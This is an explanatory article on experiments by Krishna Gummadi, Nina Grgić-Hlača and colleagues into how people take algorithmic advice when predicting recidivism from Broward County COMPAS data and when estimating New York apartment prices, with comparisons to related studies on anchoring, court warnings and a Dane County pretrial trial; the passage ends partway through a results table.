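# Krishna Gummadi's experiments on how people use algorithmic advice

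## What do these experiments measure, and how?

A decision aid is a computer program that gives a prediction or a recommendation to a person who makes the final decision. Judges in parts of the United States consult decision aids when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, and doctors consult them when making diagnoses. Krishna Gummadi, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany, has studied how people use this advice in a series of experiments with Nina Grgić-Hlača and other co-authors.

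The experiments study how people use a program's advice. People may ignore the advice, so the program's accuracy does not settle how good their decisions will be. Suppose that a program predicts correctly in 68 of 100 cases, and that a judge working alone gets 60 right. If the judge never changes a decision after reading the prediction, the court still gets 60 right, and a better program would make no difference. If the judge always follows the program, the court gets 68 right. A judge who followed it only where it was right would get at least 68 right, and probably more. A court cannot avoid the problem by letting the program decide. Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) point out in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* that US federal law gives defendants a right to have a court review their detention, and that the German constitution protects the right to a hearing before a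 competent judge.

### From fair algorithms to the people who use them

Gummadi researched large internet systems and then fairness in machine learning before turning to this question. In 2017, the European Research Council awarded Gummadi a grant for a project on "Foundations for Fair Social Computing", according to MPI-SWS's *Krishna Gummadi's Short Bio*. The proposal, as summarised on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, set out ten principles of fairness for the outcomes of computations, for the process behind them and for what users learn about both. One motive for the project, according to its final report, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4*, was the unequal accuracy of COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of committing a new crime.

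Most early work on fair algorithms treated the algorithm as if it decided alone. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues (2018) studied how fair ordinary people find the prediction of criminal risk. In the experiments from 2019 on, participants had to use the algorithm's advice themselves. Grgić-Hlača worked on both topics as a doctoral student of Gummadi and Christoph Engel, who is at the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods in Bonn.

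Most of these experiments appear in three papers. The 2019 paper, written with Engel, examines whether a machine's prediction changes laypeople's forecasts about defendants, and whether it improves them. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi, 2022) reports experiments with 901 participants on whether people listen more to a program that makes the mistakes they would make themselves. In *(De)Noise* (2024), Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues had 643 people estimate the prices of New York apartments and then review their estimates in one of five ways, to find out which way brought different people's answers closer together.

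Gummadi has since turned to AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf. In *The foundations of AI systems are flaky*, a 2026 interview with the Max Planck Society, Gummadi compares an AI model to a car engine, which does little until someone supplies fuel and connects it to a transmission. On this view, a model gets its agency from the system designers build around it and the decision power they give it.

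### One defendant, two answers

The 2019 and 2022 experiments, and one of the five conditions in *(De)Noise*, use a judge-advisor design, in which a person answers a question, sees advice, and then gives a final answer. Psychologists developed the design to study advice between people. The "judge" is the person who makes the decision, not necessarily a court judge.

One of the real cases in the 2019 experiment involves a 43-year-old man charged with burglary, a felony, who has four earlier convictions and no juvenile record. Participants read these facts in a vignette, a short description that uses the same wording for every defendant and changes only the details. It gives the defendant's sex, age, charge and its seriousness, earlier convictions and two kinds of juvenile charges, but does not mention race.

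The participant then goes through four steps:

1. The participant predicts whether the man will commit another crime within two years.
2. The participant rates their confidence in that answer on a scale from 1 to 7.
3. The advice appears. For this man, the program's estimate is that he will not commit a crime, and the text adds that the program is right for 68 percent of defendants.
4. With the first answer still visible, the participant predicts again and gives a new confidence rating.

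A participant who first answered "will" has now received opposing advice, meaning advice that contradicts the first answer, and can keep that answer or switch. The records show a new offence in this case, so switching would replace a right answer with a wrong one. Participants in the basic version of the experiment never learned the outcome. Each of them judged 50 such cases in random order.

The experiments measure the effect of the advice by comparing each participant's answer before seeing the advice with their answer afterward. If participants gave only a final answer, a match with the program would be hard to interpret, since they might have thought the same all along.

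However, people who have just committed to an answer may stick to it for the sake of consistency, in which case the experiment understates the influence of the advice. The design also doesn't match the situation of a judge who sees the score in the file before forming any view, and so never gives a first answer.

The experiments may also overstate the influence of advice, because people who get a second look at a question may change their minds without any help. Neither the 2019 nor the 2022 experiments include a group that answers twice with no advice. In *(De)Noise*, however, one group reviewed its price estimates one by one without advice, and another did the same with machine advice. For the earlier experiments, the best evidence that advice mattered is indirect. If people had changed their answers only because they got a second look, they should also have dropped answers that the machine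 had just confirmed, but in the 2022 data they did so in only about 1 percent of cases.

### COMPAS and the Broward County records

The defendants in the vignettes come from Broward County, Florida, where courts use COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a tool sold by the company Northpointe. Most defendants there fill in a questionnaire when they arrive in jail, and the software turns their answers into scores from 1 to 10 for several risks, including recidivism, or committing a new crime. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The county uses these scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

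ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, made these cases usable for research. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people the county assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 who were assessed before trial and matched them by name and date of birth to court and jail records. They counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism, leaving out traffic tickets and some minor violations. The records covered the full two years for 7,214 defendants.

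If a medium or high score counts as a prediction of a new crime, COMPAS was right about 4,716 of these people, or 65 percent. Among defendants with no new arrest, it had given a medium or high score to 45 percent of the Black defendants and 23 percent of the white ones. This difference in error rates set off much of the debate about algorithmic fairness.

The records are useful for an experiment on advice because they contain the ground truth, what actually happened in each case, so researchers can score both the participant's answer and the machine's. This ground truth is imperfect because an arrest does not prove a crime, and a person who offends without getting caught counts as not having reoffended. Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if they had been free, so the 2019 paper relies on their conduct in the two years after release, which it calls an imperfect proxy. ProPublica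 also found wrong matches between people and records in nearly 4 percent of a sample of 400. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) later reported an important mistake in how ProPublica assembled its two-year datasets. These problems affect any claim about accuracy, but they matter much less when measuring whether people changed their answers, because researchers can count changes without knowing who reoffended.

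Participants saw advice from a simple statistical model that Grgić-Hlača and colleagues trained on the ProPublica data to predict the same thing participants were asked to predict. The researchers did not use COMPAS scores because Northpointe does not disclose how it calculates them, so it is unclear exactly what they predict. The model's accuracy was 68 percent, close to that of COMPAS. The researchers regard this as a test of machine advice as it performs in the field. That seems fair for the level of accuracy, but it is less clear for the form of the advice, since a judge sees a graded score and the participants saw a plain "will" or "will not".

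The 50 cases are a random sample from 1,000 that Julia Dressel and Hany Farid used in 2018 to compare laypeople with COMPAS, so the results can be checked against theirs. Of the 50 defendants, 24 reoffended, but the model predicted reoffending for only 16. (The text of the paper gives 18, but its list of cases and its counts of answers both yield 16.) The model missed 12 reoffenders and wrongly predicted that 4 other defendants would reoffend. Its advice therefore erred mostly towards leniency, as in the burglary case.

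### Why laypeople and past cases

To isolate the effect of advice, the same kind of person has to judge the same cases with and without it. Comparing courts that use COMPAS with courts that do not would not isolate this effect, because the courts also differ in their laws, judges, defendants and charges, any of which could affect the quality of their decisions. The courts that cared most about accuracy might also have been the ones that bought the tool.

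Real judges could in principle do this with past cases. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues decided against it because judges differ in their experience with such tools and in local attitudes to jailing, whereas such differences among laypeople should spread more or less randomly across the groups. This is a stronger objection to comparing courts than to testing judges. An experimenter can also assign judges to groups at random, and in a design with two answers, each judge's answers could be compared with each other. Testing judges would provide evidence the experiment lacks about the people who actually use the advice. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues call the choice of participants the study's main limitation.

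To narrow the gap, they recruited Americans through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and selected those whose profiles listed jury service. They also asked for a prediction rather than a bail decision. Laypeople differ in how harshly they want to treat offenders, so their answers about bail would have reflected those attitudes as well as their beliefs about risk.

### Two measures of influence

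In the 2022 paper, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues define two measures of how much the advice mattered, both based on the person's first answer to each case, given before the advice, and their final answer, given after it. Overall influence is the rise in agreement with the machine between the two answers, across all cases. Conditional influence is the same rise, counted only in cases where the person first disagreed with the machine.

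In an invented example, a participant judges 100 cases and at first disagrees with the program in 30 of them. After seeing the advice, the participant switches to the program's answer in 9 of those 30 and changes no other answers. The overall influence is 9 percentage points, because agreement rose from 70 cases to 79. The conditional influence is 9 out of 30, or 30 percent.

As long as nobody moves away from the advice, agreement can rise only where there was disagreement to begin with, and one measure follows from the other:

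overall influence = share of first disagreements × conditional influence

Here that is 30/100 × 9/30 = 9/100. If some people abandon an answer that the machine shared, the share of all cases in which they do so must be subtracted from the result. The 2022 data allow a check. With the program that erred where most people err, participants first disagreed in 25.6 percent of cases and took the opposing advice in 43 percent of those, which gives 11.1 percentage points. In 1.2 percent of all cases they abandoned an answer that the program shared, which leaves an overall influence of 9.9 points.

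The two measures can rank programs in opposite orders. A second program might contradict the participant in 60 cases out of 100 and change their answer in 12 of them. Its overall influence would be 12 points, more than the first program's 9, but its conditional influence would be lower, at 20 percent. Participants would be less likely to follow each piece of opposing advice, but they would get so much more of it that it would change more answers in total. The main result of the 2022 paper follows this pattern.

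Neither measure shows whether the changes made people's answers more accurate. On a yes-or-no question, when a person and a program disagree, exactly one of them is right, so every switch either corrects an error or creates one. If the program was right in 6 of the 9 cases where the participant switched to its answer, accuracy rises by 3 points, but if it was right in only 4, accuracy falls by 1 point. The 2019 and 2022 papers therefore also compare the accuracy of first and final answers. The apartment prices in *(De)Noise* need different measures, because two estimates of a price can be close without being equal. There Grgić-Hlača and colleagues look at how readily people revise their estimates, how accurate the revised estimates are, and how much they still differ from one person to the next.

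## Does machine advice change people's predictions about defendants, and improve them?

In the 2019 experiment, machine advice changed people's predictions and improved them, but only slightly. In the first of its three studies, 103 people judged each of the 50 Broward County cases before and after seeing the decision aid's prediction. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues paid them £2 each, with no bonus for correct answers. Participants changed 390 of their 5,150 answers, or 7.6 percent.

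Most of these changes followed the advice. Participants switched to the aid's answer 340 of the 1,458 times it disagreed with them, a conditional influence of 23 percent. They changed only 50 of the 3,692 answers that the aid had confirmed, so a second look at the case probably explains few of the changes. Agreement with the aid rose from 71.7 to 77.3 percent, an overall influence of 5.6 points.

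Accuracy rose from 60.2 to 61.6 percent, but Grgić-Hlača and colleagues report no significance test for the increase. Someone who always copied the aid would have scored 68 percent. The increase amounts to about 72 more correct answers, so roughly 230 of the 390 changes corrected an error and 160 created one.

The published totals suggest that participants did not pick out the cases in which the aid was right. When a participant and the aid disagreed, the aid was right about 64 percent of the time. Accuracy rose by about 1.4 points after participants saw the advice. It would have risen by about the same amount if they had made as many switches in each direction, towards the advice and away from it, as they actually did, but in randomly chosen cases. This calculation uses rounded averages and does not rule out some skill in choosing.

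Grgić-Hlača and colleagues are more optimistic, inferring that people could sense how reliable the advice was. Participants departed from the aid's prediction more often when the defendant's COMPAS score, which they never saw, was near the middle of the scale. But this analysis covers the answers people gave, not whether they changed them. People who ignored the advice and simply found the middling cases hard would have produced the same pattern.

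### Lenient advice and harsh advice

In the study's best-known result, participants moved towards predicting no new crime 260 times and towards predicting one only 130 times. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues had expected this difference, because the presumption of innocence might make people readier to accept advice that favours the defendant. They conclude that such advice has the stronger effect.

Lenient advice does change more answers, which could be because people give in to it more readily or because it differs from their own answers more often. The counts in the paper make it possible to separate these two explanations.

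| The aid's prediction | Answers | Disagreed before the advice | Disagreed after the advice | Net share of disagreements resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will not reoffend | 3,502 | 1,149 | 939 | 18 percent |
| Will reoffend | 1,648 | 309 | 229 | 26 percent |

Participants at first predicted a new crime in 48 percent of their answers, while the aid predicted one for 32 percent of defendants (16 of 50). Lenient advice therefore contradicted participants 33 percent of the time, and harsh advice 19 percent. When the aid contradicted them, participants were, if anything, less willing to follow lenient advice than harsh advice. The asymmetry comes from lenient advice contradicting them more often.

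The last column is calculated from the published table, without a significance test. A simple test would be misleading because each person gave 50 answers and only 16 defendants received a harsh prediction. The column also does not show that harsh advice is more persuasive. The people who disagreed with that advice expected no crime, while 81 percent of answers about the same defendants predicted one. This minority may have been less sure of their answers to begin with.

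The evidence for the original asymmetry is also weaker than it first appears. The asymmetry is highly significant (p < .001) in a model that allows for differences between participants, but when Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also allowed for differences between cases, the p-value rose to .089, above the usual threshold of .05.

After participants saw the advice, the overall share of their predictions that a defendant would reoffend fell from 48.3 to 45.8 percent. This is weak evidence that decision aids would make courts more lenient. An aid that predicted reoffending more often than its users did could raise that share, even if they responded to opposing advice as these participants did.

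### Feedback and payment

Participants in the first study never learned who had reoffended, so they could not tell whether the aid was worth considering. In the second study, participants learned after each final answer whether the defendant had reoffended. Judges get far less feedback, since they hear about only some defendants, and usually much later.

Five groups of 20 people took part. One saw the cases in the usual random order. Two others saw them in orders meant to build or damage trust in the aid. In the published sequences, the aid was right about 16 of the first 20 defendants for one of these groups and only 8 for the other. The last two groups began with mostly lenient or mostly harsh advice. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found no significant effect of feedback or order on how often people changed their answers, even for the group that first saw the aid get most cases wrong.

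In the third study, participants could earn a bonus on top of their £2 under one of five schemes, again with 20 people in each. The table compares them with participants in the first study, who were offered no bonus and changed 7.6 percent of their answers.

| Group | Bonus or penalty per case | Difference in share of answers changed | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus (first study) | None | – | 61.6 percent |
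| Accuracy | +20p if right, −20p if wrong | −0.2 points | 59.6 percent |
| Avoid false alarms | +20p if right, −50p for predicting a crime that did not happen, −10p for missing one that did | −1.6 points | 61.1 percent |
| Avoid misses | +20p if right, −50p for missing a crime, −10p for a false alarm | +1.0 points | 58.4 percent |
| Weak alignment | +10p for matching the advice; otherwise +50p if right, −20p if wrong | +6.2 points | 61.3 percent |
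| Strong alignment | +10p for matching the advice; otherwise +20p if right, −50p if wrong | +7.9 points | 64.5 percent |

Paying people for accuracy did not make them use the advice more, but tying payment to the advice nearly doubled the share of answers they changed. Participants in the other schemes evidently noticed the money too and adjusted their own judgements to it, without treating the advice as a way to earn more. Those penalised heavily for false alarms predicted fewer crimes even before seeing any advice, and those penalised heavily for misses predicted more.

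The weak scheme is a strange way to reward agreement, because participants can gain on average by contradicting advice that is slightly more likely to be right than wrong. They gain from rejecting the advice whenever their chance of being right exceeds 43 percent, compared with 86 percent under the strong scheme. The analysis also counts every change of answer, whether towards the advice or away from it, so the extra changes in the weak group need not all be towards the advice.

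Strong alignment produced the highest accuracy, 64.5 percent, mainly through fewer false alarms. That figure comes from 1,000 answers by 20 people, and the paper reports no test of the difference. Paying less accurate people to copy a more accurate program would also be expected to raise their accuracy. A court that did this could at best match the program's accuracy, and would lose most of the independent judgement it kept the judge for.

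The null results count against a dramatic effect of accuracy pay, such as the one the alignment schemes had, but they do not show that feedback and pay make no difference. The estimated effect of accuracy pay on changed answers is −0.2 points with a standard error of 1.9, so the 95 percent interval runs from about −3.9 to +3.5 points. The study therefore cannot exclude an increase of 3.5 points, which would be almost half of the original 7.6 percent. For feedback, the paper gives no estimate and reports only that the effects were not significant. Both studies also used the first study as their baseline, so their comparison group was recruited separately.

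### Laypeople and what they are paid for

Judges differ in their experience with decision aids, so Grgić-Hlača and colleagues tested laypeople. As evidence that these laypeople took the work seriously, the researchers note that participants' accuracy was close to the 62.1 percent Dressel and Farid had measured in the same setting, and that their confidence varied from case to case. The sample was still unusual, since about 60 percent had a university degree, twice the share among American adults. Only 74 percent of those in the first study confirmed in the survey that they had served on a jury.

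Payment is a further difficulty with such samples. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 studies in which paid online workers made decisions with AI. Of the 88 papers that described payment, 41 mentioned only a base payment, as in the first study here. Researchers mostly did not explain how they chose the amount. Kaur and colleagues argue that the choice of payment can influence a study's conclusions, because online workers may care more about the fee than about the imagined stakes of the decision.

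A similar experiment that paid everyone for accuracy found a larger benefit from advice. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked 554 American online workers to estimate the chance that a defendant, if released, would be arrested again or miss a court date before trial. Each worker judged 25 defendants on a scale from 0 to 100 percent, in steps of ten. Only some workers saw a program's estimate. Workers gave just one estimate per defendant, so Green and Chen measured the advice's influence by comparing the two groups.

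Green and Chen scored each estimate as 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 if not. An estimate of 50 percent scores 0.75 either way, and a wrong estimate of 0 or 100 percent scores 0. People averaged 0.756 without the program's advice and 0.786 with it, while the program alone scored 0.807. The advice therefore closed about 59 percent of the gap between unaided people and the program. In the 2019 study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, advice closed about 18 percent of the gap, raising people's results from 60.2 to 61.6, compared with 68 for the machine advice alone.

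Influence was also high, at 0.61 on a scale where 0 means the advice made no difference and 1 means people adopted it completely. At that level, if workers without the program put a defendant's risk at 50 percent on average and the program put it at 30, workers who saw the program's estimate would average about 38. A graded scale allows such partial moves, while a person who answers yes or no must switch completely or not at all. The pay and the absence of an earlier answer may also have contributed to the high influence, and comparing the two experiments cannot separate these causes.

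Green and Chen found no significant difference in influence between advice that pointed to a lower risk and advice that pointed to a higher one, which fits the reading of the asymmetry given above. But when the program's estimate was higher than the workers' own, its influence was greater for Black defendants (0.68) than for white ones (0.54). Grgić-Hlača and colleagues could not have seen such an effect, because their vignettes left out race.

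Later in 2019, Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested several ways of presenting a similar program to 1,156 people. Feedback lowered scores. People who saw the program's estimates scored 0.774 on average, but those who also learned the outcome of each case scored 0.751, about the same as people who had no program. After the first outcome, which could only be yes or no, many began to answer 0 or 100 percent. This is compatible with the result of the second study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, where participants could answer only yes or no and so could not have made this mistake.

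This experiment also raises a doubt about before-and-after comparisons. One group gave an estimate, saw the program's, and then answered again, as in a judge-advisor design. Even this group's first estimates were better (0.772) than those of people who never saw the program's estimates (0.750), apparently because the group had learned from the program's advice on earlier cases. If the 103 participants in the 2019 study learned in the same way, their "unaided" answers already reflected some of the benefit of the advice, and the rise of 1.4 points understates that benefit.

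Participants could not reliably judge their own accuracy or the program's in any condition. They also did not consistently rely on the program more when it was right. Under three of the five ways of presenting the program, they relied on it less as its predictions about defendants got better.

### A judge in Dane County

The evidence from a real court comes from a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County, Wisconsin. The PSA scores the risk that an arrested person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. It leads to a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the person go without a deposit. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial's interim data. The case number determined whether the judge saw the PSA.

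The judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in 69.9 percent of cases when the judge was not given the PSA, and in 75.5 percent when the judge was. This rise of 5.6 points (standard error 2.0) is the same as the rise among the laypeople. The exact match must be partly luck, given how much the tasks differ, but it weakens the suspicion that laypeople on a website barely changed their predictions only because they had nothing at stake.

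The judge was equally lenient overall in both groups, giving about three quarters of defendants a signature bond. The PSA therefore affected which defendants received one more than how many did. This helps explain why *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), which compared how often the judge imposed each kind of bail, had reported no significant effect on decisions.

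In this court the tool was harsher than the judge, the reverse of the 2019 experiment. According to the counts in Ben-Michael and colleagues' table, when the PSA recommended cash bail, the judge departed from the recommendation in 57 percent of cases without seeing it and 48 percent after seeing it. For signature bonds, the figures were 15 and 11 percent. Cash bail recommendations accounted for most of the added agreement, 3.6 of the 5.6 points, although seeing the PSA removed a smaller share of disagreements for cash bail than for signature bonds. As with the laypeople, most of the decisions that changed moved in the direction in which the tool most often disagreed with its user. This calculation, too, has no significance test.

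It is harder to tell whether the decisions improved, because nobody can observe what a person held on cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Randomisation partly solves this problem. The two groups should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released, so if more of these people receive signature bonds in one group, fewer of them receive needless cash bail there. Ben-Michael and colleagues could therefore compare error rates between the groups without knowing the rate in either. They found no significant difference, but they present the analysis as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final result.

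The judge would probably not have done better by following the PSA more often. On its own, the tool tended to do worse than the judge, mostly because it recommended cash bail for people who did not need it. The judge may also have had information the tool lacked, such as a police affidavit or a defence lawyer's account of the person's ties to the community. The laypeople in the 2019 experiment did have something to gain from following their aid, because it was better than they were.

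In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) point out that only one judge took part, and question whether the trial shows what would happen if the judge saw the PSA every time. A judge who wants to treat all cases alike may disregard a score that is available for only half of them. Or the judge may learn the tool's patterns and apply them to the cases without a score, much as Green and Chen's participants seem to have done. Either would make the measured effect too small. Raji and Liu model this behaviour mathematically but did not observe it in this judge.

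Studies of other courts also point to limited effects. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on risk assessment in criminal justice and concluded that these tools have changed judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions only modestly at best. They discuss an analysis of sentencing in Virginia, which found that the influence of the recommendations declined over time. Another analysis, of 62 judges, found that some did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges were less likely to release defendants facing violent charges or aggravating circumstances, while those who did worse tended to jail people for having an out-of-state address, which predicted little.

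## Does it matter when and in what form the help is given?

Anchoring occurs when a number or answer that people see first pulls their later judgement towards it. In Tversky and Kahneman's classic 1974 experiment, participants watched a rigged wheel stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what share of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw 10 guessed 25 percent, and those who saw 65 guessed 45 percent. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack found the same effect in legal professionals who rolled loaded dice before sentencing a shoplifter. They gave an average of five months after a low roll and eight months after a high one.

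People using a decision aid may anchor on whichever comes first, staying too close to their own answer or to the machine's score. Gummadi's papers provide evidence only about anchoring on one's own answer, because their participants always answer before seeing any advice. In the 2019 experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants mostly kept the answers that the aid contradicted, which fits this kind of anchoring but also fits ordinary confidence in one's answer. The evidence on how strongly a score influences people who see it first comes from other researchers.

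### Scores that arrive first

In 2019, Vaccaro and Waldo ran two online experiments in which people saw a defendant's COMPAS score alongside the defendant's description, without first making their own prediction. In the first experiment, 225 people judged 40 defendants from Broward County. Those who saw only the descriptions were right in 54.2 percent of cases, and those who also saw the scores were right in 51.0 percent, which was not a significant difference. But accuracy is a poor measure of the scores' influence, because people can move their predictions towards a score without getting more cases right.

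The second experiment directly measured how much the scores influenced participants' ratings. Vaccaro and Waldo lowered every score by three points for one group and raised it by three for another, within the limits of the scale. The first group rated the defendants' risk at 3.88 on average and the second at 5.96. The displayed scores differed by at most 6 points, so the ratings moved by at least a third of that difference. Vaccaro and Waldo concluded that the scores act as anchors. However, participants had no reason to doubt that they were seeing real COMPAS scores. The experiment shows that the scores had a large influence, but not that this influence was excessive or that it depended on participants seeing the scores first.

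Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) tested the effect of timing in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*. They asked 531 American online workers to estimate the probability that offenders from Pennsylvania would be rearrested within three years, and to give a yes-or-no prediction. One randomly chosen group saw an algorithm's risk estimate along with the description of the offender. The other group answered first, then saw the estimate and could revise their answers.

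People who saw the program's estimate before answering ended up further from it than people who answered first, which is the opposite of what a stronger early anchor would produce. The first group's estimates were 16.1 percentage points from the program's on average, against 13.3 points for the second group's final estimates. The second group had been 18.8 points away before seeing the program's estimate. If both groups would have made similar estimates unaided, seeing the program's estimate late moved people about twice as far (5.5 points) as seeing it early (2.7 points). Yes-or-no predictions matched the program's equally often in both groups, and accuracy was almost identical.

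One possible reason is that a separate screen with a new number and a request to revise encourages people to change their estimates. Workers who answered first also reported revising more often, which Fogliato and colleagues think may reflect a greater awareness of the program's influence. The result is a reason to doubt that showing a score early always increases its influence, but it comes from people who spent a median of ten seconds on each case. The evidence on accuracy is also mixed, since Green and Chen had found that people who answered first predicted better.

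### The Wisconsin warnings

Courts have tried to limit the influence of scores in another way, by attaching warnings. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that a report to a sentencing judge may include a COMPAS score only if it also tells the judge about the tool's limits:

- The company does not disclose how it calculates the scores.
- The scores rest on data about groups and cannot identify a particular high-risk individual.
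- Nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.
- Studies had questioned whether it disproportionately classifies minority offenders as high-risk.
- Its developers made it to help the corrections department after sentencing.

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested these warnings, without Gummadi, in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*. They asked 878 American laypeople with jury experience to decide on bail in fifty past cases. The warnings changed how likely participants thought a new crime was and how confident they felt, but did not change whether they granted bail or make them better at identifying the defendants who reoffended. Using plainer language or telling participants that the machine's predictions were not very accurate did not change these results. Similarly, in Vaccaro and Waldo's first experiment, a third group saw a caution about minority offenders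 beside each score and was right in 53.5 percent of cases, not significantly more than the group that saw the score alone.

A belief can change without changing a decision. Someone who refuses bail whenever the risk is above 50 percent will still refuse it if their estimate falls from 70 to 60 percent. Fogliato and colleagues found a similar pattern among workers who answered before seeing the program's estimate. On average, these workers moved their probabilities 37 percent of the way towards the program's, but their agreement with its yes-or-no predictions rose only from 61.7 to 65.4 percent. They saw only the program's probability, so they had to work out its yes-or-no prediction themselves.

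Engel and Grgić-Hlača also ran a version without the first, unaided decision, and the court's warnings still did not change bail decisions. This is evidence against the idea that the warnings failed only because participants had already committed to a decision. The test measured the effect of the warnings, not the effect of seeing the prediction early, so it does not show how strongly the prediction anchored participants.

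One combination of measures did change decisions, but it made them worse. When Engel and Grgić-Hlača gave participants feedback, paid them for correct answers and showed them strong graphical warnings, the effect was clearly significant. Participants followed the advice less, and they did so when it was closer to the truth. Without the warnings, feedback and payment had a small, weakly significant effect.

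A warning could do harm even if it reduced trust in right and wrong advice equally. Suppose that a program contradicts someone 100 times and is right in 64 of those cases, about the rate in the 2019 experiment. If such a warning cuts the share of opposing advice that the person follows from 30 to 20 percent, the person loses 6.4 corrections and avoids only 3.6 errors. The participants with graphical warnings did something worse, since they became more cautious about the better advice. The court's warnings list reasons to distrust the tool in general, but they don't help a judge recognise which defendants it is wrong about.

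### When following advice is a bias

Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, objects to describing reliance on AI advice as anchoring. Being influenced by a wheel is an error because the wheel contains no information about African countries, but a program that is usually right does contain information, so ignoring it would be the error. Collins is criticising Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), who in *Deciding Fast and Slow* told online workers that a program was 85 percent accurate at predicting whether students would pass a class, then reversed some of its predictions so that it was right only 58 percent of the time. Workers with more time rejected more of the reversed predictions, which Rastogi and colleagues took as a sign of weaker anchoring. Collins replies that it is reasonable to believe the accuracy figure an experimenter provides, even if the belief leads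 to mistakes.

Rastogi and colleagues do offer a definition that could settle such disputes in principle. In a simplified form:

odds after the advice = odds before the advice × (strength of the advice)^β

The strength of a piece of advice is the rate at which the program gives it for people who reoffend, divided by the rate for people who do not. β is the weight a person gives the advice. Someone who updates by Bayes' theorem has β = 1, someone who anchors on the advice has β > 1, and someone who gives it too little weight has a β between 0 and 1.

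Suppose a participant puts a defendant's risk of reoffending at 60 percent, or odds of 1.5. The program, which is right about 68 percent of reoffenders and 68 percent of everyone else, predicts no new crime. The strength of that advice is 0.32/0.68, or 0.47, so the odds should fall to 0.71, a risk of 41 percent. A participant with β = 2 would go down to 25 percent. One with β = 0.5 would stop at 51 percent and, on a yes-or-no question, would not change their answer.

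It is hard to know how much weight the advice deserves. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) point out in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* that when people do not know how a program produces its recommendations, Bayes' theorem gives no single right answer without further assumptions. Knowing the program's stated accuracy is not enough either. The aid in the 2019 experiment used much the same facts as the participants, so its advice partly repeated what they had already considered and deserved less weight than Bayes' theorem would suggest from the stated accuracy alone.

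The weight people give advice therefore cannot prove a bias on its own. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, found that experts moved about halfway (0.51) from their own assessment to the machine's, and describes this as moderate anchoring. But if two estimates are equally good and their errors are independent, it is best to weight them equally. The experts also relied more on the machine under time pressure, which could be anchoring or a reasonable response to having had less time to form their own view.

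Better evidence would be people's answers moving toward a number they know to be random, such as a roll of dice they believe to be fair. An effect of order would also be better evidence, because a sensible person with the same information should reach the same final answer whether the score comes early or late. Fogliato and colleagues did find an effect of order, so people were probably doing something other than sensible updating, but the score had more influence when it came late. Suffel (2026), in *Anchor-In-The-Loop*, describes a laboratory experiment that varies both the order and warnings about accuracy, but it has no results yet.

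People can also depart from Bayes' theorem without relying too much on the machine. Kovach and colleagues asked 377 Americans how likely it was that people in photographs were over 21, before and after an AI recommendation. Under the theorem, people should change their estimates relatively little when they are nearly certain and more when they are unsure. Participants did the opposite, changing their estimates most when the AI contradicted a confident answer, even when they had information about the AI's accuracy. Kovach and colleagues also cite a study in which Agarwal and colleagues concluded that radiologists gave AI advice too little weight. In some settings, people may therefore rely on machines too little, rather than too much as is commonly feared.

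### Help without an answer

A program can also help people without giving them an answer to anchor on. In *(De)Noise*, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues used this approach to reduce noise, the unwanted variation between different people's judgements of the same case. Participants first practised on ten apartments on New York's Upper West Side, learning the asking price of each after guessing it. They then estimated the prices of 30 more without feedback, and then reviewed their estimates.

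Two groups reviewed all 30 apartments one by one. The first had no help, while the second saw the price that a statistical model predicted from features such as floor area and monthly fees. In tests, this model was off by $143,200 on average. The other three groups reviewed the apartments in 15 pairs and could revise both of their own estimates for each pair. One of these groups saw random pairs. For the other two, a program chose pairs in which the participant disagreed with most people about which apartment cost more. Only the last group was told about the disagreement.

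To build that program, the researchers had 800 other people compare 1,000 pairs of apartments, with 20 people judging each pair. The researchers gave confident answers more weight and trained a model to predict the majority's choice, which it did with 98.4 percent accuracy. The program then checked the 435 possible pairs of the experiment's 30 apartments for contradictions with the participant's own prices, starting with the pairs where the model was most confident. If someone had priced apartment A at $600,000 and apartment B at $900,000, but the model predicted that most people would call A more expensive, that pair could come up for review. No apartment appeared in more than three pairs.

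The researchers measured an estimate's error as its distance from the apartment's asking price, and its noise as its distance from the average of all participants' estimates for that apartment. The table shows how much each distance shrank, averaged over the 30 apartments.

| Form of review | Estimates revised | Reduction in error | Reduction in noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One by one, no help | 29 percent | $7,600 | $2,300 |
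| One by one, with the machine's price | 67 percent | $104,900 | $122,200 |
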